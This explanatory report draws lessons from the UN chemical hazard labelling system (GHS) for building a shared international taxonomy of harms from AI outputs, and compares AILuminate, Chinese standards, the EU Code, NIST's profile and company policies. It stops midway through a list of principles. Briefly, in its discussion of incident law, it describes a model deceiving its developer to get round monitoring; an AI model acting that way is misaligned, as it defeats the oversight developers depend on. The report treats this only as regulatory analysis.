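# Building and maintaining a shared international taxonomy of hazards from AI outputs: what the chemical labelling system (GHS) teaches

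## What is a hazard taxonomy, and why would countries share one?

A hazard taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a thing can cause harm, with rules for deciding where a given case belongs. Chemical regulators have used such lists for decades, and since 2003 they have had a common one, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS). It is a voluntary United Nations system for classifying chemical hazards and wording the warnings on labels and safety data sheets, the standard documents that suppliers send with a chemical. Its negotiators meant it to replace national rules that had developed separately and often led to different classifications of the same chemical.

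Work on AI hazards is at an earlier stage. Governments, AI companies and standards groups each keep lists of the harms that AI outputs can cause, and these lists overlap but do not match. An output is anything an AI system produces, including text, images, audio, video, code, and actions it takes through tools such as a web browser. Whether these groups could do what the chemical regulators did depends first on what those regulators built and what was wrong beforehand.

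### Class, category, cut-off value and label

Diesel fuel is a good example because it doesn't fit neatly into the chemical labelling system. The rulebook is the tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023). An eleventh edition followed on 12 September 2025, according to Trace One's *Europe*, a regulatory news page. In the GHS, a *hazard class* is a kind of hazard, such as flammable liquid, carcinogen or corrosive to metals. A *hazard category* is a level within one class. A *cut-off value* is the number or criterion that separates one category from the next, or classified chemicals from unclassified ones.

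For flammable liquids the main number is the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a flame or spark ignites the vapour above the liquid in a standard test. The initial boiling point separates the top two categories. The United Nations table and its label elements come to this:

| Category | Flash point | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 23 °C, boiling at 35 °C or less | Flame | Danger | Extremely flammable liquid and vapour |
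| 2 | below 23 °C, boiling above 35 °C | Flame | Danger | Highly flammable liquid and vapour |
| 3 | 23 to 60 °C | Flame | Warning | Flammable liquid and vapour |
| 4 | above 60 and up to 93 °C | None | Warning | Combustible liquid |

A liquid with a flash point above 93 °C is outside the class. The category determines the *label*, which is the set of elements printed on the container, including the three in the right-hand columns.

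Diesel and similar oils have flash points from 55 to 75 °C, so some fall below the 60 °C cut-off between Categories 3 and 4 and others above it. A batch with a flash point of 58 °C goes in Category 3 and gets a flame symbol on its label, while a batch at 62 °C goes in Category 4 and gets no flame. Any cut-off will separate some nearly identical things. A note to the table therefore lets the *competent authority*, the national or regional body that applies the GHS in its own law, decide which of the two categories these fuels go in. The measured flash point also depends on the test. Open-cup tests generally give higher readings than closed-cup tests, so a classifier who has only an open-cup result subtracts 5.6 °C from it.

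To classify a substance, someone, usually the producer, gathers the data on it, reviews them to identify possible hazards, and compares them with the agreed criteria. The GHS supplies these criteria rather than a list of chemicals. A list can go out of date, as the UN training institute UNITAR notes in *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024). Category numbers are comparable only within a hazard class, so a Category 1 flammable liquid is not necessarily as dangerous as a Category 1 metal corrosive. For carcinogens, the categories rank the strength of the evidence rather than the substance's potency.

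Writers on AI usually use "category" for what the GHS calls a class, as in "the hate category". The chemical negotiators also used their terms inconsistently. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, ran the group that drafted the labelling rules. The ILO's *Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001) acknowledges that participants had used "hazard class", "hazard level" and "hazard category" for the same thing. The drafters chose "class" for the kind of hazard and "level" for its degree, and the published GHS kept "class" but changed "level" to "category". From here on, *class* means a kind of hazard, for both chemicals and AI outputs, *category* means only a GHS level, and *severity level* means the equivalent for AI outputs.

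### Hazard and risk

A can of petrol in a locked shed and the same can beside a bonfire are equally hazardous, but not equally risky. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, and in a chemical it comes from intrinsic properties such as flammability or toxicity. Risk is the likelihood of harm, and it comes in once somebody considers exposure. The ILO group worked with a formula that the GHS still carries:

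hazard × exposure = risk

Describing risk as hazard times exposure means that the risk is small if either factor is small, though the multiplication isn't literal. A warehouse worker cannot make a solvent less flammable but can keep it away from sparks. The label is there to prompt the worker to do so.

The US State Department's 1997 progress notice on the negotiations, *International Harmonization of Chemical Safety and Health Information*, gives an example of when hazard labelling applies. A nurse mixes a cancer drug for a patient. The drug's hazard is the same for both people, but hazard labelling does not apply when the patient takes a dose, because a drug regulator has already judged the risk acceptable. Workplace rules on data sheets and training do apply to the nurse, who has no medical reason to be exposed to the drug.

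The GHS deals mostly with hazards and leaves exposure limits and other decisions about managing risk to each country. Countries disagree about consumer labels. Some base them on the likelihood of injury, while others hold that buyers have a right to know about the hazard itself. The ILO group argued over this at length and found a broad range of opinion, and the GHS now has an annex for authorities that prefer risk-based labels.

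This distinction is harder to maintain for AI outputs. A chemical's flash point doesn't depend on who handles it, but the harm from a paragraph of text often depends on who reads it. Accurate figures on painkiller overdose are reference material for a pharmacist and a danger to a person in crisis. If the keeper of a taxonomy treats the reader as part of exposure and classifies the text alone, much ordinary medical information will count as hazardous. If the keeper instead includes the reader in the definition of a class, the *grader*, the person or model that decides how to classify an output, needs facts about the reader that may be unavailable.

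### Four systems and one drum

A 1992 ILO study found that any common scheme would have to incorporate four major systems, namely those of the United States, Canada and the European Union, and the UN's recommendations for transport. A UN committee had published the first transport recommendations in 1956. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which drafted the health and environmental criteria, described transport as the only largely harmonised sector in its *Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards* (2001). But the transport rules dealt with physical hazards and acute poisoning, because exposure in transit is brief and the main worry is an accident. They offered little protection against long-term exposure, such as that of a factory worker who breathes a vapour for twenty years.

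The systems also disagreed about whether some chemicals were hazardous at all. The State Department wrote that a chemical in the United States might count as flammable in transport but not in the workplace, or as a carcinogen in the United States but not in the European Union. Its notice names no chemicals. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, the American workplace standard before the GHS defined a flammable liquid as one with a flash point below 100 °F (37.8 °C). Diesel, which has a flash point of 55 °C or more, was not "flammable" under that definition. A transport rule with a higher limit could classify liquids as flammable that the workplace standard did not.

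Several American agencies also had their own requirements, under separate statutes, for transport, workplaces, consumer goods and pesticides. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), shows the effect with ToxiFlam, an invented product that is both flammable and toxic if swallowed. It sets out the different labels ToxiFlam would need in the United States and abroad.

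For exporters, this meant more paperwork. A firm selling one product in the United States, Canada and the European Union generally needed at least three sets of labels and data sheets, according to the State Department, and Japan might require another. OSHA reported that some multinationals estimated that over 100 different hazard communication rules applied to their products. Small firms struggled most because they could not keep staff to follow the changes. Users were also confused, since an importer might receive a chemical with warnings that did not match the local ones, or with no warnings, and many countries had no system at all.

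This is decent evidence that the rules conflicted, but weaker evidence of how much the conflict cost. The State Department had favoured harmonisation since 1984 but had no figure for the savings. It wrote that the differences "may" amount to a barrier to trade, and asked companies for sample labels and cost data.

### The 1992 mandate and its four goals

The UN Conference on Environment and Development, the "Earth Summit", gave the political instruction in 1992. Chapter 19 of its action plan, Agenda 21, called for a harmonised hazard classification and a "compatible" labelling system, with data sheets and easily understandable symbols, "if feasible, by the year 2000". According to the OECD, the word "compatible" was chosen because a common classification looked achievable, but common labels might not suit every sector. The work finished in 2001, a UN sub-committee adopted the GHS in December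 2002, and the first edition appeared in 2003.

The group that coordinated the negotiation set four goals in its terms of reference, and the GHS still lists them:

- to protect people and the environment better, through warnings that users in any country can understand;
- to give a ready framework to countries without a system;
- to reduce the need to test and evaluate chemicals;
- to ease trade in chemicals whose hazards someone has properly assessed.

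Shared criteria serve the goal of reducing testing. If every authority classifies a substance by the same criteria, one valid test result is enough for all of them, and laboratories use fewer animals. The negotiators added a rule that authorities should accept existing valid data when they reclassify a chemical, since the new system would otherwise have led to widespread retesting.

Countries could still regulate different things. Under the *building-block approach*, an authority chooses which hazard classes and categories to adopt but may not change their boundaries. For example, a country may cover flammable liquids in Categories 1 to 3 and leave out Category 4. It may not move the 60 °C boundary between Categories 3 and 4 to 65 °C, or adopt Category 3 without the two more severe categories. The OECD said that different cut-offs for any use of the system "would be contrary to harmonisation".

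Results on the second goal are mixed. The framework exists, but UNITAR, citing a 2019 UN assessment, reports that the GHS was "not operational in more than 120 countries", mostly developing countries and economies in transition. The goal was meant to help many of these countries. A 2023 global agreement asks all governments to implement the system by 2030.

### What AI outputs have in common with the drum

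A harm taxonomy of AI outputs has four main uses. Testers write prompts for each class and count how often a model responds with something harmful, so the taxonomy determines what goes into the test set. Engineers build filters, often smaller language models, that block outputs in the listed classes. People who keep incident databases need classes to sort and count reports of actual harm. Legislators attach duties to particular kinds of output. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines a "deep fake" and requires those who use AI to make one to disclose that they did.

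Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polls open on Wednesday when they open on Tuesday. Llama Guard 3, a filter model that Meta released in 2024, has a hazard class for elections that covers false statements about when, where and how to vote, so an engineer using it would expect to block the answer. The first full version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons published the same year, has twelve hazard classes but none for elections. A tester following those classes would have no reason to ask the question, so a model could score well and still give voters the wrong day.

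Of the four goals, reducing testing has the clearest counterpart in AI. Developers and public institutes can end up testing the same model under different lists of hazards. If they sorted their results into one shared set of classes, several authorities could use them. This would save less testing than in chemistry, because a model's behaviour can change with every release, while a pure substance's flash point stays the same. A shared list would remove only the duplicate testing within each release.

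A ready framework would also be useful to a government with no AI testing staff of its own. But publishing a system is not enough to get it adopted, as the 120 countries that have not adopted the GHS show.

A shared AI taxonomy would have to protect people differently from a chemical label, which reaches the person holding the container. The taxonomy mostly reaches testers and engineers, while the user may see only a refusal, so the people who build and check the filters are the ones who need to understand each class in the same way. But if the keepers of several lists agreed only on the classes they already had in common, elections would drop out of the example above, and users of the stricter filter would be worse off. The chemical negotiators guarded against this by adopting the principle that harmonising must not lower the level of protection.

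The trade argument for a shared taxonomy is doubtful for AI outputs. A company that offers one model in thirty countries is somewhat like a chemical exporter. But negotiators could settle a difference between two flash-point limits without anyone giving up a conviction, because the disagreement is technical, while countries often differ deliberately about hate speech, blasphemy or sexual content. Shared classes would let the company describe an output once for all thirty governments, but it would still have to follow thirty sets of rules about what it may show, much as a chemical exporter with a single GHS label still faces different exposure limits in each market.

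## Where do existing AI harm taxonomies agree and disagree?

The chemical negotiators had only four major systems to reconcile, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public database, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, holds over 1,700 risks taken from 74 frameworks. Many of these frameworks are research papers that nobody has to follow. A shared taxonomy would mainly have to reconcile the lists that people already use to grade models, approve services, enforce duties or close accounts. Six stand out: an industry benchmark, two Chinese documents, an EU code, an American profile, and the usage policies of the companies that build the models.

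### Six lists and who wrote them

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group chose the hazards for MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark by consensus. The group was open to anyone but consisted mostly of researchers and engineers. The paper's authors work at companies such as NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Intel, at universities, and in one case at the European Commission's AI Office. Nobody has to use the benchmark, although its first stated objective is to "enable an international standard for a set of hazards".

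Its twelve classes fall into three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy;
- contextual hazards: specialised advice and sexual content.

A tester may leave out a contextual class where it doesn't matter, for instance sexual content in an application for adults. This is close to the GHS's building-block approach. Each class's definition separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Under suicide and self-harm, a chatbot may give information about suicide but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Graders decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any of the twelve definitions but need not say which one, so AILuminate scores give little evidence on whether two graders would put the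 same answer in the same class.

The benchmark covers voting under specialised advice, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling day is within its scope. But graders check such answers only for a disclaimer or a referral to a reliable source, and are instructed not to assess accuracy. They would therefore pass an answer that gives the wrong day with a disclaimer and fail a correct one that has neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

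*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is China's nearest counterpart. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and is meant to support their filing, testing and evaluation.

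The standard's appendix lists 31 types of risk. TC260, the committee that administers the standard, also published its forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which lists 31 types in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as breaches of intellectual property, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers from services that need high reliability, such as medical ones. Providers must screen training data for the 29 types in the first four groups and test the model's output for all 31.

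A catalogue entry under the drafters' own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an earlier draft, explains that the requirements support the 2023 Interim Measures, which bind services directly. A provider that ignored the list would probably find it harder to file its service. Translation problems can start as early as the title. Both English titles use "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*, which also means "safety".

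TC260's second list, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is broader. The committee released it on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Leading research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it, according to Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, describes risks within the technology, such as bias and weak robustness, and risks from its use, which the drafters divide into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to new material on labour markets and on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, alongside the Party's continuing concern with information content. The Framework is guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China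 Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first version a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and large-scale harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include privacy, discrimination, public mental health, and illegal or false content. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are legally binding.

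In the United States the nearest equivalent is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in July 2024 to help organisations manage risk. Its twelve classes are CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation, meaning confident false answers; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration. At least two of these, environmental impacts and value chain, cannot be found by examining outputs. A chatbot's text doesn't show how much electricity it used, for example.

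Usage policies bind users by contract. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) examined 16 of them, from nine developers, as they stood by early 2024. One was OpenAI's revision of January 2024, which prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. It also covered political manipulation and interference with democracy more fully than the previous version, and it dropped an earlier entry on military uses and warfare. Companies rewrite these policies often, so these details are already out of date. A company can enforce its policy by closing accounts on its own platform, but it has little control over somebody who runs a downloaded copy of the model.

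### Eight classes in five documents

The table compares eight classes of output across five of these lists. It omits the Chinese Framework because most of its risk groups are too broad to compare with a single class. The entries for the Chinese standard follow the 2024 wording of the appendix. "Further risk" means a risk that the EU Code gives as an example but does not require every developer to assess.

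| Class | AILuminate | Chinese standard | EU Code | NIST profile | OpenAI policy, 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Own class | Under others' rights | Further risk | Own class | Prohibited | All five, scope differs |
| Self-harm | Own class | Under physical and mental health | Further risk, as public mental health | Under dangerous content | Promotion prohibited | All five, detail differs |
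| Hate and discrimination | Hate only | Nine kinds of discrimination, plus ethnic hatred | Further risk | Two classes | Prohibited | All five, scope differs |
| Sexual content | Pornography (optional class) | Obscenity | Child abuse and non-consensual images | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Restricted to protect minors | Similar name, scope differs |
| False information | Defamation, and advice without a disclaimer | Harmful falsehoods, inaccurate answers | Manipulation required, false content a further risk | Confabulation, information integrity | Deception and disinformation | Similar name, scope differs |
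| CBRN weapons | Own class, with explosives | Not named | Required | Own class | Under weapons | Four of five |
| Loss of control | None | None | Required | None | None | EU only |
| Undermining the state | None | Several entries | None | None | None | China only |

Three classes appear in all five columns, but none would if the EU column listed only what the Code requires and left out the further risks. CBRN weapons would come closest. The Chinese standard doesn't name them, but a grader could place instructions for a nerve agent under its catch-all entry for other unlawful content, and the Framework does name the subject. The gap therefore probably reflects how the standard's drafters divided their work rather than a disagreement about nerve agents. Loss of control is similar. Among these five documents the class is confined to Europe, but China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI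 Application Security Classification* notes that Framework 2.0 also covers it.

Shared class names are a greater danger to negotiators than missing classes because they look like agreement. AILuminate's hate class covers content that demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not for their profession. The Chinese list includes occupation among its kinds of discrimination. A chatbot's contemptuous joke about lawyers would therefore pass under AILuminate and could fail under the Chinese list, although an English speaker might reasonably call both classes "hate and discrimination".

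The taxonomies also define privacy differently. AILuminate's class covers non-public information that could undermine somebody's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or a bank account number. The MIT subdomain for privacy also includes correct inferences about a person. If a chatbot correctly guesses a man's religion from his public posts, the guess falls within the MIT definition, but it would count under AILuminate only if a grader thought it could undermine his security.

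A cell marked "own class" doesn't show differences like these, so a useful crosswalk needs to show how close each match is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) does this. It maps the taxonomy of the authors' own audit firm to 18 external frameworks and labels each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. The leaking of personal information has exact matches in four frameworks, including the MIT database and AIR 2024. The class for worse outcomes among protected groups has no exact matches, only nine close ones and one broad one across eight frameworks. By design, the mapping does not treat a harm as equivalent to a procedure, such as carrying out an impact assessment.

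The firm's own auditors assign the labels by hand, and at least one label looks doubtful. They call the EU's ban on social scoring a close match for unequal outcomes, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the ban as "a distinct and narrower anchor", so "narrow" would fit their scheme better. Category numbers can also be inconsistent. In the MIT group's 2024 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the group's website swaps the two numbers. A crosswalk that relied on the numbers alone would therefore put phishing in the same category as weapons.

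### What the comparative studies counted

AIR 2024 is the closest AI equivalent to the ILO's inventory, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It lists the risks explicitly mentioned in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and in the 16 company policies, based on a line-by-line reading. Similar passages were grouped by hand, without language models, to avoid invented entries. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

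The figure of 314 overstates how many different harms the policies name, because 132 of the entries are combinations. The researchers paired every type of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72 entries, and every discriminatory act with every protected characteristic, which gave another 60. The third level, with its 45 classes, is better for comparing countries.

At that level the EU and Chinese documents each cover 23 classes and the American one somewhat fewer. The paper gives the number common to all three as seven, but it names ten:

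- automated decision-making;
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems;
- advice in heavily regulated industries;
- unfair market practices;
- misrepresentation;
- violations of specific rights;
- unauthorised privacy violations;
- types of sensitive data;
- discriminatory activities;
- other unlawful activities.

The last class is a catch-all, so it is easy to agree on. The absence of weapons, self-harm and child abuse is more surprising, because people usually expect these classes to be universal. In 2024 the governments agreed mostly on classes concerning decisions and rights, and much less on those concerning the content that chatbots produce.

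The companies agreed on different categories. The comparison sorted their 16 policies into 13 sets, all of which mentioned privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and other unlawful activities. The companies agreed less on the details. Harassment had 11 subcategories, including bullying, threats and the publication of private details, and no company named more than six. No company policy covered harm to workers, such as undue surveillance, although the US executive order did. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the US part of the comparison no longer describes current policy.

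The MIT database covers far more documents and has a different aim. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions and asked experts for missing work. They copied each risk into the database with its quotation and page number. They then sorted the risks into the existing classification that fitted best, revising it until every risk had a place. The final version had 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the latest version, from December 2025, which adds nine frameworks and about 200 entries.

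In the 65 documents that Slattery and colleagues analysed, the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains. The widest mentioned 19, and none covered them all. Some of the results are:

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
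| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

Toxic content, the main target of most output filters, appears in only a third of the documents but accounts for a larger share of the individual risks than any other row here. This is probably because the few lists that cover it split it into many categories, such as hate speech, extremism and pornography. These percentages measure how often people wrote about a subject, not how much harm it does. They also can't show whether two documents cover the same thing, and the researchers warn that authors use terms such as "privacy" inconsistently.

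Other researchers have used the MIT subdomains as a common reference, but the categories match only loosely. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares the subdomains with a taxonomy built from Reddit discussions. It matches toxic content to four separate classes in the Reddit taxonomy, including mental health crises and deepfakes, and finds no counterpart there for environmental harm or AI welfare. *Regulating AI* (2026) maps the risks in reports by US state AI committees. It assigns one sentence about biased training data to two subdomains, unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. One researcher did the matching and consulted others when needed, so somebody else might have classified the sentence differently.

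Larger comparisons exist, but they are rougher. MIT researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped over 1,000 governance documents to shared taxonomies (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) acknowledges that most of the documents are American and that a language model classified them, so the patterns are only indicative.

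Governance documents also often name a risk without setting binding rules for it. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64. These scores are one person's judgements in a forum post, but AIR 2024 shows a similar gap. The EU documents it covers mention 23 classes of risk, of which only 7 carry binding duties under the AI Act.

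### Why the lists differ

The taxonomies differ partly because they serve different purposes. AILuminate's testers send one prompt and grade one answer, so they need hazards that can show up in a single reply. MLCommons therefore excludes bias, which a grader may need a long conversation or many comparisons to see, without taking a view on whether it is harmful. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who classify hazards for auditing, split a class whenever it would take two different test methods and merge classes that auditors would always test together, which gives them 70 classes.

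*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) surveys several other ways that researchers sort harms. Weidinger and colleagues sort them by whether they arise in the system's capabilities, in people's use of it, or in society at large. Shelby and colleagues sort by the kind of harm, such as unfair allocation or interpersonal harm. Yampolskiy sorts by cause, asking whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. Slattery and colleagues found that they could not merge lists of causes with lists of harms, so they published two taxonomies.

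The taxonomies also disagree because they classify different things. AILuminate sorts single answers, so it has no place for loss of control, which is a property of a model rather than of a piece of text. The Chinese standard covers training data as well as answers, and the EU Code covers what a model is capable of. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) records that a draft issued by TC260's secretariat on 15 July 2026 goes further and classifies whole applications.

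Incident databases classify events that have already happened. Two taxonomies can classify the same event differently and both be correct, because one may record the cause and the other the harm. Suppose police arrest the wrong man because a face recognition system matched his photograph to someone else's. Under the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, an annotator would record the system's goal (face recognition), its technology, and the probable technical failure, perhaps skewed training data. Under CSET's harm framework, the annotator would record a violation of the man's rights. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that CSET's framework also separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that occurred from harm that could reasonably have occurred.

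Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude from such cases that several taxonomies can usefully exist side by side because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several. The argument is sound, but somebody has to label the incidents under each taxonomy, and the same review reports that none has been applied to the whole database. Readers therefore can't yet get a complete count of incidents by cause or by harm.

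Differences between legal definitions matter more, because a company must know whether it has to report an incident. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers cases where no harm has occurred but a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition. If a developer caught a model doing this before any harm occurred, it would have to report the incident under California's law but not under the EU definition. Sidhu and colleagues think authorities must eventually reconcile conflicts like this, but they don't see the coexistence of several taxonomies as the same kind of problem.

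Law also shapes the companies' lists. In AIR 2024, the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two companies that stated they served mainland China, covered more than 90% of the classes in the Chinese Interim Measures. These were also the only two companies to name four classes, including disruption of social order and unfair market practices. Their policies may not reflect what their engineers believe, because a company copies the classes its regulator will ask about and would presumably copy different ones elsewhere.

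But disagreements about what counts as harm underlie some laws. AIR 2024 has a class for celebrating suffering, which 12 of the 13 sets of policies mention. Cohere's guidelines prohibited belittling victims or violent events. Mistral's terms prohibited denial of well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited whitewashing wars of aggression. Each version reflects a particular history, but the companies could probably accept a common class with all three as examples.

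Text that undermines the state is harder to agree on. Chinese regulators treat text that incites subversion or separatism as a hazard to filter out. AIR 2024 includes such entries in its taxonomy, but describes forcing companies to avoid some of them as censorship. More precise wording would help graders in different countries recognise the same text, but it would not settle whether that text belongs on a list of harms.

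## How was the GHS negotiation organised?

The chemical negotiators started from overlapping and conflicting lists, as AI negotiators would. They took fourteen years to get from the first resolution to a UN-endorsed text, and spent the early part of that time working out who would draft what.

### From 1989 to 2003

The process began at the International Labour Organization (ILO), which passed a resolution in 1989 on harmonising the classification and labelling of hazardous chemicals at work. In 1990 it adopted a convention on chemical safety. According to United Nations slides on the history of the GHS, a country that adopts the convention must have a system for classifying and labelling chemicals. Countries without one therefore had a reason to want a system they could copy.

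The ILO then estimated how much work harmonisation would take. Experts met in Geneva on 14 and 15 November 1991 to review the estimate and recommended a coordinating group. Lube's *Global Harmonisation of Hazard Communication* (2017), a trade magazine article first printed in November 2000, gives the later dates. The OECD agreed on 20 November to take part. Officials from the ILO, the OECD, the World Health Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the UN transport committee designed the group at two meetings, the second on 19 December. The group had formal approval by 29 January 1992.

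The group was therefore already working more than four months before the Earth Summit of June 1992. The summit gave the work political backing and a target date, but it did not have to set up a body to do it. Supporters of a shared AI taxonomy may likewise do better to start the work before a summit than to wait for one.

In April 1994 governments met in Stockholm and set up the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety, which recommended finishing the classification criteria by 1997 and the labels and data sheets by 2000. Delegates from 83 countries attended the Forum's second session, in Ottawa in February 1997. They supported a non-binding instrument without ruling out a binding one later, according to the American expert's account in the United Nations' *Report on the Second Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety* (1997). The drafters therefore knew that the text would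 not bind governments while most of the criteria were still open, which probably made it easier to compromise.

Both deadlines slipped. The OECD approved most of the health and environmental criteria in November 1998, the criteria for damage to specific organs in November 2000, and the last rules for mixtures in June 2001. The transport committee had finished the physical criteria by October 1999, except those for the flammability of aerosols. In the same month, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) resolution *Reconfiguration of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (1999) created the GHS Sub-Committee, which would take over the system from 2001.

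The coordinating group delivered the combined text in 2001, and the Sub-Committee adopted it in December 2002. ECOSOC endorsed it on 25 July 2003 in its resolution *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2003) and invited all governments to implement the GHS by 2008.

### Who drafted what

No existing body had all the expertise, so the coordinating group gave each subject to a *focal point*, an international organisation responsible for one part of the drafting.

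| Subject | Focal point | Who took part | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and environmental hazards, later also mixtures | OECD | Member governments, with advisory bodies for industry and trade unions | OECD test guidelines and early work on acute toxicity |
| Physical hazards | UN transport committee, with the ILO | Government transport experts | The existing transport definitions |
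| Labels and data sheets | ILO | Governments, employers and workers | A review of existing labels and of research on how well people understand them |

The OECD subdivided its share by effect, such as cancer or skin irritation, and assigned each effect to a working group of member countries. Each group wrote one paper on the existing rules and another with recommendations. The transport committee had two working groups, one for reactive substances such as explosives and one for flammable ones. They agreed to start from the transport definitions and adjust them for workers and consumers. According to Lube, the ILO's working group had members and observers from eleven countries, including Brazil and China.

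The coordinating group met twice a year to assign work and check progress. The ILO provided its secretariat, and the United States chaired the group in 1997. On paper, its members came from the four major systems, other interested countries, international organisations, industry, labour and environmental groups. Attendance in May 2000 was less balanced. The United Nations' *Draft report on the sixteenth consultation* (2000) lists 43 participants, excluding the secretariat, of whom 14 came from companies or trade associations, including Shell, Procter & Gamble and Eli Lilly. Two came from trade unions, and none came from an environmental or consumer group. Brazil and China were the only developing countries that sent officials.

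One meeting may not be typical, but ECOSOC also noted the "relatively poor representation" of developing countries in its 2003 resolution. The drafters generally worked in English only, according to the United Nations' *Reconfiguration of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (1998). Language would matter more for AI outputs, because graders in each country have to apply a definition of hate or obscenity to text in their own languages.

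The foreword to the GHS (United Nations, 2021) credits "extensive goodwill and the willingness to compromise". A more practical reason that three separate drafts became one system is that the same few people also worked on all of them. The ILO (2001) lists nine members of the group that drafted its labelling text, and eight of them had attended the coordinating group's meeting the previous May. Of those eight, Anna-Liisa Sundquist of Finland also chaired the OECD's task force, Gregor Oberreuter of Germany reported to the meeting on physical hazards, and Kim Headrick of Canada presented the work on mixtures. Headrick also warned that an outline of the final document rested on the consensus of a very small group.

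People drafting an AI hazard taxonomy would need a similar division of labour, because someone who can tell whether an answer would help a person make a nerve agent is rarely the right person to judge defamation. They would also need some people who sit in several of the groups, which is harder to plan for.

### The ten principles

The coordinating group wrote ten principles into its terms of reference, and the focal points followed them. In the wording that the State Department published in 1997, they come to this:

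1. Harmonising must not reduce the protection of workers, consumers, the public or the environment.
2. Classification covers only hazards that arise from a chemical's intrinsic properties.
3. The result is a common basis from which each sector selects the parts it needs.
4. The work covers both the criteria and the means of communication, such as labels and data sheets.
5. All the existing systems will have to change, with transitional measures.
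6. International organisations of employers, workers and consumers should take part.
7. The drafters should consider whether the intended readers understand the information.
8. Authorities should accept validated existing data when they reclassify a chemical.
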